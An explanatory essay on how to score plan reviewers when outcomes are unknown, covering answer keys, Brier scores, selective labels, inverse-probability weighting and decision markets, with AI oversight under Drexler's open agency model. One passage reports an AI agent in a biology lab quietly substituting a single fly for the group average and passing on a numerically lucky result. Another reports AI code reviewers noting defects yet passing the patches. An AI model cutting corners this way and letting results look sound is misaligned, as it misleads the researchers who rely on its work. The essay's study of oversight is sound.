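# How to Score People Who Review Plans When Nobody Yet Knows Whether the Plans Work

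## What does scoring a plan reviewer require?

Plan review means judging a written proposal for a sequence of actions before anyone acts on it. Engineers, grant committees and town councils do it routinely, and users of AI systems now do it too. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of AI agents as everyday assistants, people reviewed and edited the agent's plan before the agent started work, because the plan could be wrong. Some reviewers are presumably better than others, but to find out which, a researcher has to score their judgments against a standard. Such a standard usually exists for checking computer code, but mostly does not exist for checking plans.

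Researchers who run code-review experiments often know where the errors are because they put them there. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 developers to review a change to a Java program. The change covered five files and contained two planted bugs. One bug was in a function meant to give customers at membership levels 2 to 4 a 10% discount. The code tested for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. A comment above the function stated the rule, so there was little room to argue that the code was right. The researchers recorded which bugs each developer reported and found that developers had 64% lower odds of spotting this one when its file came last instead of first.

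### Detection and false alarms

The list of planted bugs is an answer key, a record of which items are flawed and where. Researchers score reviewers against it by calculating a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. The detection rate, which medical statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of flawed items that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. The Java experiment gives only a detection rate, because every developer saw a change with both bugs in it and nobody saw a clean one.

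A detection rate alone is close to worthless, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect one. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a less extreme case. Three Claude models reviewed the same 90 patches (small changes to a program), of which 55 were wrong and 35 correct by the study's final labels. The reviewers were AI models, and the first author's firm makes a tool that uses such reviewers, but the arithmetic would be the same for people. The cheapest model, Haiku 5.5, rejected 12 of the wrong patches (22%) at its low effort setting and 20 (36%) at medium, but it also went from rejecting 2 of the correct patches to rejecting 7. The study scores reviewers by averaging the detection rate with the share of correct patches they accept, so anyone who rejects everything or accepts everything gets .5. Haiku scored .581 at low effort and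 .582 at medium, which means the extra effort led it to reject more patches but made it almost no better at telling wrong patches from correct ones.

Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that were right, can mislead just as badly. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed 30 people plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms, a task simple enough that a computer can check whether a plan works. A conventional planning program's plans were all correct, and a language model's were correct half the time. Participants judged two plans from each planner and got an average of 1.76 right for the conventional program and 1.52 for the language model. Chen, Yang and colleagues took the difference, which was not statistically significant, as some support for the idea that people evaluate better planners more accurately. But somebody who accepted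 every plan unread would have scored 2 out of 2 on the conventional program and 1 out of 2 on the language model. Because the conventional program's plans were all correct, the 1.76 shows only that participants wrongly rejected 12% of them, not whether they could catch a flaw.

The meaning of a published false-alarm rate also depends on its denominator. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems that referee scientific papers, reports the share of a system's flags on clean papers that a panel judged clearly false. Because the denominator is the number of flags, the rate can rise even when the reviewer makes fewer mistakes. With a more structured prompt, GPT-5.5's false flags on machine-learning papers fell from 12 to 9, but its rate rose from about 9% to 13% because its total number of flags fell from 131 to 69. *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects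 in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020) instead reports a count. In one trial, inspectors who used the new method averaged 1.7 false defects, while those who used a rival method averaged 5.4. A count suits long documents, including many plans, because they have no obvious number of sound places to divide by.

### Probabilities instead of verdicts

A verdict of accept or reject doesn't record how sure the reviewer was. Shen and colleagues note that a measure covering all possible thresholds for rejection would require reviewers to report graded confidence. Reviewers can do this by stating the probability that each plan is flawed. The Brier score, a common way to score these probabilities, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the plan is flawed and 0 if it is sound. A perfect score is 0, and a reviewer who always answers 50% gets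 0.25.

Here are two imaginary reviewers and four plans:

| Plan | Answer key | Reviewer A: probability of a flaw | Squared error | Reviewer B: probability of a flaw | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flawed | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Flawed | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 3 | Sound | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 4 | Sound | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Brier score | | | 0.105 | | 0.2175 |

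If both reviewers reject any plan they think is more likely flawed than not, their verdicts are identical. Each catches plan 1, misses plan 2 and passes the two sound plans, for a detection rate of 50% and no false alarms. A gets a better Brier score because A had real doubts about plan 2 and B had hardly any. B scores only a little better than someone who answers 50% every time.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means reviewers get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If a reviewer thinks a plan is 70% likely to be flawed, answering 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Answering 100% would raise the expected penalty to 0.30, and answering 50% would raise it to 0.25.

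Scoring still requires a 1 or a 0 for every plan. That number can come from an answer key or from what happened when somebody carried out the plan. "Is this plan flawed?" and "Will this plan fail?" are different questions, and researchers have to decide which one to ask reviewers.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Giving the right verdict and naming the right flaw are separate tasks, but studies often score only the verdict, as Chen and colleagues did with the robot puzzle. Under that scoring, a reviewer who rejects a plan because she dislikes its budget is marked correct even if the real flaw is in the schedule. The author may then trim the budget and resubmit the plan with the flaw intact.

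Shen and colleagues looked at both. Across all settings their AI reviewers rejected wrong patches 205 times. In 146 of these cases the review named the defect that the failing test checks, in 23 it named the defect in part, and in 36 it named something else. The acceptances are stranger. Of the 290 reviews that passed a wrong patch, 111 described the defect in their comments and passed the patch anyway. A researcher who recorded only verdicts would put those 111 down as defects that the reviewer never noticed, and one who recorded only comments would put them down as catches. (Language models did this coding and no person checked it, so the figures are rough.)

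Scoring the flaw a reviewer names requires a more detailed answer key, which may be incomplete. Shen and colleagues had coders re-examine 27 rejections of wrong patches without telling them the known defect. The coders judged that 24 of the rejections reported a real defect within the scope of the task, but the earlier coding had recorded 5 of those 24 as naming something other than the known defect. A reviewer who finds a real problem that the researchers missed therefore loses marks. This should happen more often with plans, since few people would claim to have listed everything wrong with a sizeable plan.

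Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 participants review AI-made plans for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained one deliberate error each: a wrong step, a missing step, or superfluous steps. The researchers checked by hand whether participants' written feedback identified the error, and separately counted how often participants accepted flawed work and how often they rejected sound work. The study is limited in what it can show about reading plans because participants saw each plan together with the draft that the AI system had written from it. The draft carried the same error, so participants could have found it there.

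### What plans lack

Some plans can be checked against a correct answer. A computer can do this for the robot puzzle. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) gives its AI judge an expert's plan to consult, but tells the judge that other routes may also be valid and that a plan fails if it cannot reach the correct answer, even if it looks consistent. This approach doesn't work for a hospital merger, a vaccination campaign or a five-year research programme, because none of them has a single correct answer.

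A plan's results come late. A programmer can run a test in seconds, but it may take years to learn whether the merger saved money. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) called social policy problems that resist definitive solution "wicked". *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and the environment, restates one of the properties they listed, which is that such problems have no immediate or ultimate test because their consequences continue for a long, perhaps unlimited, time. A study has to stop measuring at some point, and a plan that looks good then may look bad later.

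Nobody can observe what would have happened under a plan that was not carried out, which researchers call the counterfactual. A programmer can run the old and new versions of a program on the same input, but a town that builds a bypass never sees the same ten years without it. A good result is therefore weak evidence for the plan, since a different plan, or no plan, might have done better. There is even less evidence about rejected plans, because outcomes exist only for the plans that reviewers approved, a gap known as selective labels.

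People also have to agree which results are bad, and those with different values often don't. Rittel and Webber wrote that policies for social problems "cannot be meaningfully correct or false". They are right that the answer key depends on an agreed standard, but their claim seems too strong for the cases that matter most to a reviewer, since an evacuation plan that leaves out the town's hospital is bad on nearly anyone's values. The answer key for a code study is better than anything available for most plans, but it too depends on what somebody decided the program was supposed to do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes planted bugs that are wrong only by the convention of some trade, such as an insurance calculation that divides by a fixed 365 days instead of the actual number, and someone who doesn't know the convention would see nothing wrong. Shen and colleagues changed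 11 of their 90 labels after a recheck, and a model that went through the 55 wrong patches judged that the original request clearly required the tested behaviour in only 6 of them.

### A flaw is not the same as a bad result

Even if every plan went ahead, the results came in at once and everybody agreed on which results were bad, they would still make a poor answer key, because sound plans can fail by chance and flawed ones can succeed. Suppose that 50 of 100 plans are sound, each with an 80% chance of success, and the other 50 are flawed, each with a 40% chance. A perfect reviewer flags exactly the flawed 50. On average, 10 of the sound plans and 30 of the flawed ones will fail, so she will have flagged 30 of the 40 failures and 20 of the 60 successes. Although she made no mistakes, scoring her against results would give her a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 33%.

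The key should therefore record flaws. A flaw is a feature of the plan that makes its expected result worse, given what could be known when the author wrote it. The expected result is the average of all possible results, weighted by how likely each is. An archive that moves its collection into a basement beside a river that floods about once in twenty years has a flawed plan, even though the basement will probably stay dry for the next ten years. If another archive studies the flood maps, moves uphill and loses everything to a burst water main that no survey showed, the result is terrible, but the plan had no flaw that anyone could have found.

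Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, report a case in which a bad method produced a good result. A computational biology laboratory was testing AI agents, and one agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate averages for each fly and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the final figures fell within the permitted error and the agent passed. The team noticed the shortcut only when they read through how the agent had reached its answer, which the lead researcher called "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The agent took the shortcut while it was working, not in a written plan. If a plan had included it, a reviewer would have been right to object, but a score based on results would have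 counted the objection as a false alarm.

Under this definition, identifying a flaw takes more than knowing the outcome. Someone has to judge what the plan's author could have known and how likely the various results were, and competent people may disagree on both.

### Plan review in the open agency model

The open agency model, an AI safety proposal by Eric Drexler of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, relies heavily on plan review. In this model, generative models propose many different plans on request, most of which are discarded. Other systems, meant to be diverse and independent, criticise and compare the proposals. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan step by step, within a budget and a schedule. Drexler contrasts this with the more familiar picture of a single AI agent that has its own goals, forms plans that nobody else may be able to read, and acts on them.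 In a follow-up essay, *Role Architectures*, he makes choice among plans "a human function", supported by AI evaluation and explanation.

The arrangement is appealing because it might be safe even if its parts are only fairly reliable. Drexler wants the stakes of any one proposal or evaluation to be small, with plans open to revision as results come in. This limits the harm from a wrong judgment, but only where the early steps reveal the problem and somebody can still undo them. Otherwise, safety depends partly on whether the people choosing the plans, with their AI critics, can tell a flawed plan from a sound one. Passi and Singh stress that an agent can also go wrong in carrying out an acceptable plan.

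Anyone who built such a system would want to know whether the AI critics are any good, and there is some evidence for critics of code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports that language models caught many more inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, though some of those reviewers lacked the specialist knowledge the tasks required. The researchers could make this comparison because they knew which bugs had been inserted. Making the same comparison for plans requires a set of known flaws or a substitute for one.

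## Why is it not enough to watch the plans that are carried out?

The obvious substitute for a list of known flaws is to carry out the plans and see what goes wrong. But organisations mostly carry out only the plans that their reviewers approve, so the results cover only part of each reviewer's work. Suppose that a reviewer reads 1,000 plans, of which 200 are flawed, and judges them like this:

| | Rejects | Approves | Total |
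|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Sound plans | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Her detection rate is 60% (120 of 200) and her false-alarm rate is 10% (80 of 800). We assume for now that carrying out a plan always shows whether it was flawed. Researchers who follow the approved plans will then find 80 flawed ones, which are her misses, and 720 sound ones. They know that she rejected 200 others, but not that 120 of those were flawed (her catches) and 80 were sound (her false alarms).

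The results of the approved plans are compatible with a very wide range of skill. If all 200 rejected plans were flawed, the reviewer's detection rate would be 71% and she would have no false alarms. If none were flawed, her detection rate would be zero and her false-alarm rate 22%. If only 100 of all the plans were flawed, someone who rejected 200 at random would, on average, also approve 80 flawed plans and 720 sound ones.

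### Selective labels

This is the problem of selective labels, where a "label" is a recorded outcome. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) credits the term to *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which uses bail as its example. A court learns whether a defendant will return only if the judge releases him. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) faced the same problem when comparing judges with an algorithm, because the data contained no crime outcomes for defendants the judges had jailed.

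D'Amour ran into this problem as a graduate student, while advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. If a human officer had granted a loan that the software would have refused, he could look up whether the borrower repaid. But there was no repayment record for loans that the officer had refused and the software would have granted. Anyone who asked an AI model to review our 1,000 plans after the fact would have the same problem. If the model approved 50 of the 200 plans that the human reviewer had rejected, nobody would know how many of those 50 were misses.

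Medical statisticians have known a version of this problem for much longer and call it verification bias. Doctors typically send patients for a definitive test, such as a biopsy, only if a cheaper test looks abnormal. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of these have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy and 5 of these have cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan appears to detect 91% of cancers (50 of 55). But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so the scan probably missed about 50 cancers, and the corrected estimate of the detection rate is 57%.

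Plan review has the opposite bias from medical testing. Doctors check the cases that a test flags, so they see most of its catches and few of its misses, which makes the test look more sensitive than it is. Organisations carry out the plans that a reviewer does not flag, so they see her misses and few or none of her catches, and she can look as though she catches nothing.

Using approved plans to fill in the missing results of rejected plans that look similar on paper is unreliable if the reviewer knew something that the records don't contain, such as that the contractor was close to bankruptcy. Two plans may then have identical files even though she had a good reason to reject only one of them. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such information leads to misleading evaluations. *Identification and Inference for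 Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reports a range of possible values when the decision-maker may have seen more than the records show. It gives a single figure only by assuming that the recorded information accounts for the selection and that every case had some chance of being selected.

### Carrying out some rejected plans at random

Researchers can design a study to meet both conditions. Suppose they pick a tenth of the rejected plans at random and carry those out too. On average, these 20 plans will include 12 flawed and 8 sound ones. Each represents ten rejected plans, so the researchers count it ten times, giving 120 catches and 80 false alarms. Together with the 80 misses and 720 correct approvals, these counts give the true detection rate of 60% and false-alarm rate of 10%. If the researchers counted each of the 20 plans only once, they would calculate a detection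 rate of 13% (12 of 92) and a false-alarm rate of 1% (8 of 728).

The general method is inverse-probability weighting. If a plan had a chance *p* of being carried out, it counts 1/*p* times. Approved plans that were certain to go ahead count once. So:

Estimated detection rate = (sum of 1/*p* over the flawed plans that ran and that the reviewer had rejected) ÷ (sum of 1/*p* over all the flawed plans that ran)

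The false-alarm rate uses the same formula with sound plans in place of flawed ones. The weighted counts are right on average because a plan adds 1/*p* to the count with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, and *p* × 1/*p* = 1. (A ratio of two such counts is very slightly off in small samples.)

Being right on average doesn't make any single estimate precise. Each plan adds (1 − *p*)/*p* to the variance of its count, or 9 if the plan has a one-in-ten chance of being run. For the 120 catches, the variance is 120 × 9 = 1,080, so the standard deviation is about 33. An estimate one standard deviation too low would give a detection rate of 52%, and one standard deviation too high would give 66%. Drawing exactly 20 plans, instead of giving each rejected plan its own one-in-ten chance, narrows the range to about 55% to 64%. If the researchers ran only one rejected plan in a hundred, the standard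 deviation would be about 109, nearly as large as the 120 catches they were trying to estimate.

Cronin and Vickers object that corrections of this kind are unreliable when they rest on very few cases. In their example, the corrected detection rate is 77% if 2 of the 40 patients with normal scans have cancer, and 87% if only 1 does. In their simulations, a screening study of 5,000 patients in which a tenth had the definitive test was about as precise as a study of 100 patients who all had it. The correction is more stable in the plan example. Flawed plans are common among those the reviewer rejects, so one more or fewer in the sample of 20 changes the detection rate by only about two percentage points. The correction would be less reliable for a reviewer who rejected just 20 plans in 1,000, because a sample of a tenth of those would contain only two plans.

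The rejected plans to be carried out also have to be chosen at random, or at least with probabilities the researchers know. If a manager chooses them, she will pick the promising ones, and the weights will inflate the reviewer's estimated false-alarm rate. The standard medical correction, published by Begg and Greenes in 1983, likewise assumes that only the test result affects who gets the definitive test. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* notes that when doctors also consider other information about the patient, even the estimated share of positive results that prove correct becomes biased.

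Researchers can do this fairly easily when following up a case is harmless. *Evaluating predictive screening for children's post-injury mental health* describes a study of 290 participants in which following up a low-risk child required only an assessment. For efficiency, the researchers planned follow-up assessments for all 85 participants labelled at risk, but only for the first 92 of the 205 labelled low-risk. They then used the Begg and Greenes method to estimate how the others had fared. The first 92 are not quite a random sample.

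### Plans too dangerous to try

Finding out whether a rejected plan works means carrying it out against the reviewer's advice. That may be acceptable for a marketing campaign or a small research grant, but not for a change to a city's water treatment that the reviewer thought would poison people. Medicine has a milder form of this limit. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that giving every patient the same definitive test may not be ethical.

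One response is to set *p* lower for riskier plans and to zero for the worst. Any value above zero keeps the estimate right on average, though lower values increase its variance. A value of zero removes the plan from the study, and no weighting can correct for that. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the usual corrections need every case to have some chance of being observed, and that this is rarely a reasonable assumption under selective labels, because cases that humans find very easy to reject never produce an outcome.

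A reviewer's most important catches may be the plans that are too dangerous to carry out. Suppose she caught 120 of 200 flawed plans, and 40 of those 120 were too dangerous to run. The researchers can then estimate her performance only on the other 160 flawed plans, of which she caught 80, so her detection rate falls from 60% to 50%. A study that excludes such plans should therefore report how many it excluded and avoid describing the result as the reviewer's detection rate for all plans.

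Another response is to judge the dangerous plans by a different standard, such as a panel's opinion. Radiologists did something similar in a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lung). Of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later evidence of an embolism. But mixing standards can create bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better standard for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look too good on both counts. With plans, the direction of the bias would depend on the panel. A panel that tended to side with the reviewer would count some of her false alarms as catches.

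### Comparing two reviewers

Researchers can learn which of two reviewers is better without carrying out any rejected plans. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) proves that when researchers randomly assign cases to two ways of deciding, they can find the difference between the two error rates even though they can't find either rate.

Suppose a second reviewer receives another 1,000 plans, drawn at random from the same source. She approves 60 flawed plans and 720 sound ones, compared with 80 and 720 for the first reviewer. Because the draw was random, the two piles contain the same number of sound plans on average. Both reviewers approved 720 of these, so they rejected about the same number. The second reviewer approved 20 fewer flawed plans, so she made about 20 fewer errors per 1,000 plans. The researchers can work this out without knowing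 how many plans were flawed, but they can't calculate detection rates. Catching 20 more flawed plans would be a big improvement if there were 100 of them and a small one if there were 280.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the method in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge received an algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation on whether to require cash bail in some bail hearings but not in others. In interim data from about 1,900 hearings, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.

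The method assumes that results depend only on the decision, not on how somebody reached it. In the trial, this meant that an arrestee's behaviour must not depend on whether the judge had seen the scores. The assumption is harder to defend for plan review, because reviewers usually write comments and authors use them. If the second reviewer's approved plans do better because her comments improved them, the calculation will count that improvement as skill at spotting flaws. To measure detection alone, researchers would have to withhold the comments until the plan has been carried out, which an organisation may reasonably refuse to do.

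### The effect of luck

So far we have assumed that carrying out a plan reveals whether it was flawed, but researchers usually learn only whether it succeeded. Suppose that sound plans succeed 80% of the time and flawed ones 50% of the time, and that all 1,000 plans are carried out, so there are no selective labels. On average, 160 of the 800 sound plans and 100 of the 200 flawed ones will fail, giving 260 failures and 740 successes.

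The reviewer rejected 120 flawed plans, of which 60 fail, and 80 sound plans, of which 16 fail. If the researchers count every failure as a flaw, her measured rates will change even though her judgment has not. They will credit her with catching 76 of the 260 failures, a detection rate of 29% instead of 60%. She also rejected 124 of the 740 plans that succeed, so her measured false-alarm rate will be 17% instead of 10%.

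A perfect reviewer would have a detection rate of 38% and a false-alarm rate of 14% by this method, while someone who rejected a fifth of the plans at random would score 20% on both. The gap between the two rates for a perfect reviewer is 100 points when the key records flaws, but only 25 points when it records failures. Our reviewer's gap shrinks in the same proportion, from 50 points to about 12.5. On average, this kind of luck gives neither of two reviewers an advantage, as long as a plan's luck is unrelated to who would have rejected it, but it makes all reviewers look much more alike.

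Asking reviewers for probabilities doesn't avoid this problem. A reviewer who knew exactly which plans were flawed would give each of those a 50% chance of failing and each sound plan a 20% chance. Her expected Brier score would be 0.178. Someone who knew nothing about individual plans and answered 26% every time (the overall failure rate) would get 0.192, which is only 0.014 worse.

If researchers knew the success rates of 80% and 50%, they could undo the shrinkage by arithmetic, but to learn those rates they would have to know which plans were flawed. They could also average the luck out by running each plan many times, which is possible for a leaflet that a hundred clinics can use and impossible for a merger. (A later section considers whether simulations can supply the repeats.)

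Luck and selective labels can also mislead in combination. Most organisations see results only for the plans they approve. In this example, 184 approved plans fail but only 40 of them were flawed, so a manager who blamed the reviewer for every failure would be wrong 78% of the time.

### How many plans would be enough?

Suppose that researchers want to show that a reviewer with a detection rate of 70% is better than one with 60%, when both have a false-alarm rate of 10%. By the usual convention, they want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. When they know which plans are flawed, a standard approximation for the number of flawed plans that each reviewer must read is

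7.85 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

Since one plan in five is flawed, each reviewer has to read about 1,800 plans. The same kind of calculation gives rough figures for the other designs in this section, if each reviewer reads a separate random pile:

| Which plans run | Plans per reviewer, if running a plan reveals any flaw | Plans per reviewer, if it reveals only success or failure |
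|---|---|---|
| All plans | 1,800 | 8,700 |
| Approved plans and a random tenth of the rejected ones | 7,400 | 63,000 |
| Approved plans only, comparing the share of each pile that was approved and went wrong | 2,600 | 23,000 |

The last design needs far fewer plans than the one with the random tenth, because no result counts ten times. But it shows only that one reviewer approved fewer bad plans than another. That reviewer might have rejected more plans of every kind, so the researchers also have to compare how many good plans each reviewer approved. The random tenth is worth the extra plans when a study needs actual detection and false-alarm rates, but it adds little when the aim is to rank reviewers.

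Having both reviewers read the same plans can greatly reduce the number of plans needed. About 400 could be enough if all the plans run, their flaws come to light, and the better reviewer catches everything the other one does. If their catches are unrelated, using the same plans barely reduces the number. The number also falls roughly with the square of the difference between the reviewers, so a gap of 20 points needs about a quarter as many plans as a gap of 10.

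Even so, most organisations don't have as many plans as the right-hand column lists, and each plan has to finish before anyone can count it. The Nigerian business plan competition described in the next section is one of the few programmes with enough plans to try something similar.

### Paying for honest forecasts

Reviewers may also change their answers if they know how researchers will score them. If a reviewer's score depends only on how her approved plans turn out, she can protect it by rejecting anything doubtful. Economists and computer scientists have studied a closely related problem in decision markets, where experts forecast the result of each available option and a decision-maker uses the forecasts to choose one. In the original proposal, forecasts about the options not chosen are void.

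*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how scoring only the plans that are carried out can reward a lie. A company is choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes that the chance for solar is only one third. The company will pay her according to how much she improves the forecast for the option it chooses. If she is honest about both, it will choose wind, and she will earn nothing because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she is honest about solar but claims that wind is hopeless, it will choose solar, and she can expect a reward for correcting the solar forecast. The company then ends up with what she believes is the worse investment. The scoring rule is related to the Brier score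 and would be proper if the forecasts had no effect on the choice.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, an earlier paper by Chen, Kash and colleagues, proved that a scoring rule can make honest forecasting strictly the best policy only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Suppose two experts disagree only about an option that the company will certainly not choose. Any given forecast would earn either expert the same expected score, so no scoring rule can make honesty strictly best for both.

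When every option has some chance of being chosen, the company can fix the problem by dividing each score by that chance. If it chooses wind with probability 90% and solar with probability 10%, a score for solar is multiplied by ten. The expert's expected total is then the same as if the company had tried both options and scored both forecasts, so she gains nothing by steering the choice. The same weighting was applied to the random tenth to measure the expert, and here it also motivates her. Chen, Kash and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare evenly only if any question might be marked and those less likely to be marked count for more.

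The company must also sometimes choose the option that the experts predict will do worse. It can make this rare, but if it chooses that option with a chance of one in a thousand, it must multiply the resulting score by a thousand, and its maximum payment grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. The theorem also assumes that experts care only about their expected payment and have no stake in which option wins. That is doubtful for many reviewers, who may work for the department whose plan they are judging.

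Later work has looked for ways to avoid the random choice. In the 2014 paper, Chen, Kash and colleagues show that a decision-maker can ask a single expert to recommend a plan, always follow the advice and tie the expert's reward to the result. This can produce good decisions, but it yields no forecast that can be scored for the plans the expert advised against. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes scoring experts on how well they predict something other than the result, such as private evidence that the decision-maker already holds about one of the plans. Since that evidence exists whichever plan is chosen, the decision-maker can score the experts and still choose the plan that looks best. Wang and Pfeiffer tested the idea only in simulations with two plans. It requires evidence that is related to the plans' quality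 and that the experts haven't seen, and experts who are good at predicting that evidence must also be good at judging the plans.

A simpler option for researchers who only want to measure reviewers is to keep the forecasts sealed and let somebody else choose the plans. The reviewer then can't influence which plans run, so an ordinary proper scoring rule makes honesty her best policy for every plan that might go ahead. But she still has no reason to think hard about a plan she is sure nobody will try.

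## How well have judgments made in advance matched results?

A few studies have largely avoided the problem of selective labels by tracking the results of plans regardless of how reviewers judged them. In these studies, the judgments mostly had little or no relation to the results. How much this counts against the reviewers depends on which plans they saw, how many there were and what the researchers treated as a good result.

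### Business plans in Nigeria

The largest of these studies uses data from YouWiN!, a Nigerian business plan competition for people aged 40 or younger. Its first round attracted 23,844 applications in 2011. The organisers gave each a basic score, offered the top 6,000 applicants a four-day training course, and received 4,517 full business plans. Twenty trained judges, half from a Lagos business school's enterprise centre and half from the accountancy firm PwC, marked the plans out of 100 on ten criteria, such as management skills, the market and job creation. The plans were anonymous, averaged 13,000 words, and typically took 30 to 45 minutes to mark.

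The organisers awarded 1,200 grants averaging almost $50,000. The 480 entrants with the best scores nationally or in their region won outright, and a lottery among the remaining semi-finalists decided the other 720, so plans with middling scores also received money. Three years later, 94% of winners and 58% of non-winners were running a business. McKenzie and Sansone, in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, could therefore compare scores with results for more than 1,050 winners and more than 1,050 non-winners.

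Among non-winners, higher scores went with slightly worse survival, employment, sales and profits, though none of these relationships was statistically significant. Among winners, the scores did not predict survival, sales or profits. They did predict employment, but explained only about 2% of the variation in it. Higher-scoring winners also received larger grants, and the relationship with employment was not significant when McKenzie and Sansone allowed for grant size, though it was in some of their other models. Profits varied widely among winners still in business, with a firm at the 90th percentile earning 100 times as much as one at the 10th.

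One of the ten criteria, "ability to manage", predicted outcomes better than the total mark. Among non-winners it predicted all four outcomes, even after a correction for testing multiple criteria, but among winners it predicted none. The mark for the judge's overall impression had no significant positive relationship with any outcome in either group.

The organisers had a second team re-mark 204 of the plans, and its average was within 0.4 points of the original. This is limited evidence that the marking was reliable, because two teams can give the same average mark while disagreeing about which plans are good.

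The judges seem to have predicted poorly mostly because the task was nearly impossible, rather than because they lacked skill. McKenzie and Sansone's simple statistical models, based on characteristics such as the owner's age, gender and reasoning ability, explained 4% to 13% of the variation in employment, sales and profits among non-winners, and 2% to 8% among winners. Machine-learning methods with 566 possible predictors did no better on average. The best models identified only about 20% of the firms that ended up in the top tenth, compared with 10% for random picks. Still, a short puzzle test of the owner's reasoning predicted the future of a non-winner's business better than a trained judge's total mark for the plan did.

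### Earlier screening, and a different result in Ghana

The judges never saw most of the applicants. In the World Bank's *Can predicting successful entrepreneurship go beyond “choose smart guys in their 30s”?*, McKenzie warns that the result applies only to people who had applied online, passed the first cut and finished a detailed plan. Of those invited to the training, 64% had a university education, compared with 5.5% of young Nigerians overall. Judges might predict results much better in a less select group.

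Screening weakens correlations because it leaves a narrower range of plans to tell apart. If *r* is the correlation between scores and results in the full pool, and screening on the scores shrinks their spread to a fraction *u* of what it was, the correlation among the survivors is

*ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If the correlation would have been 0.3 among all applicants and screening halved the spread of scores, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.16 after screening. With 1,050 firms, any correlation above about 0.06 would be statistically significant, so McKenzie and Sansone should have detected it. But the formula assumes that scores are equally informative across the whole range, and judges may be good at spotting hopeless plans but poor at ranking decent ones. McKenzie and Sansone did not think this was the main explanation, but their sample included only 199 plans that had not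 reached the semi-finals.

Marcel Fafchamps and Christopher Woodruff got a more encouraging result from a competition they ran in Ghana and reported in 2017. According to McKenzie and Sansone, judges' evaluations and survey measures in Ghana each had some predictive power that the other lacked. The Ghanaian firms had been operating for nine years on average and none was a start-up, whereas 63% of the Nigerian sample wanted to found a new firm. An established firm has past sales, and its future sales tend to resemble them. The two results are compatible, but they make it hard to generalize about whether judges can predict business success. McKenzie and Sansone also cite research in richer countries that found judges' scores had some predictive power for start-ups.

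### Research ideas before and after the work

After three years, a business may have little to do with the plan that the judges read. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, kept people closer to the plan. They took ideas for experiments on language models from their earlier study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), and recruited 43 researchers to carry them out. Experts in the earlier study had scored the written proposals without knowing who or what had produced them. Human researchers had written 19 of the 43 ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had generated the other 24.

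Each participant chose some topics and received an idea from them at random. Participants could change details of the experiments but not the core method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper about it. Fifty-eight experts, some of whom had also reviewed proposals for the earlier study, then scored the papers and the code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average scores out of 10:

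| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

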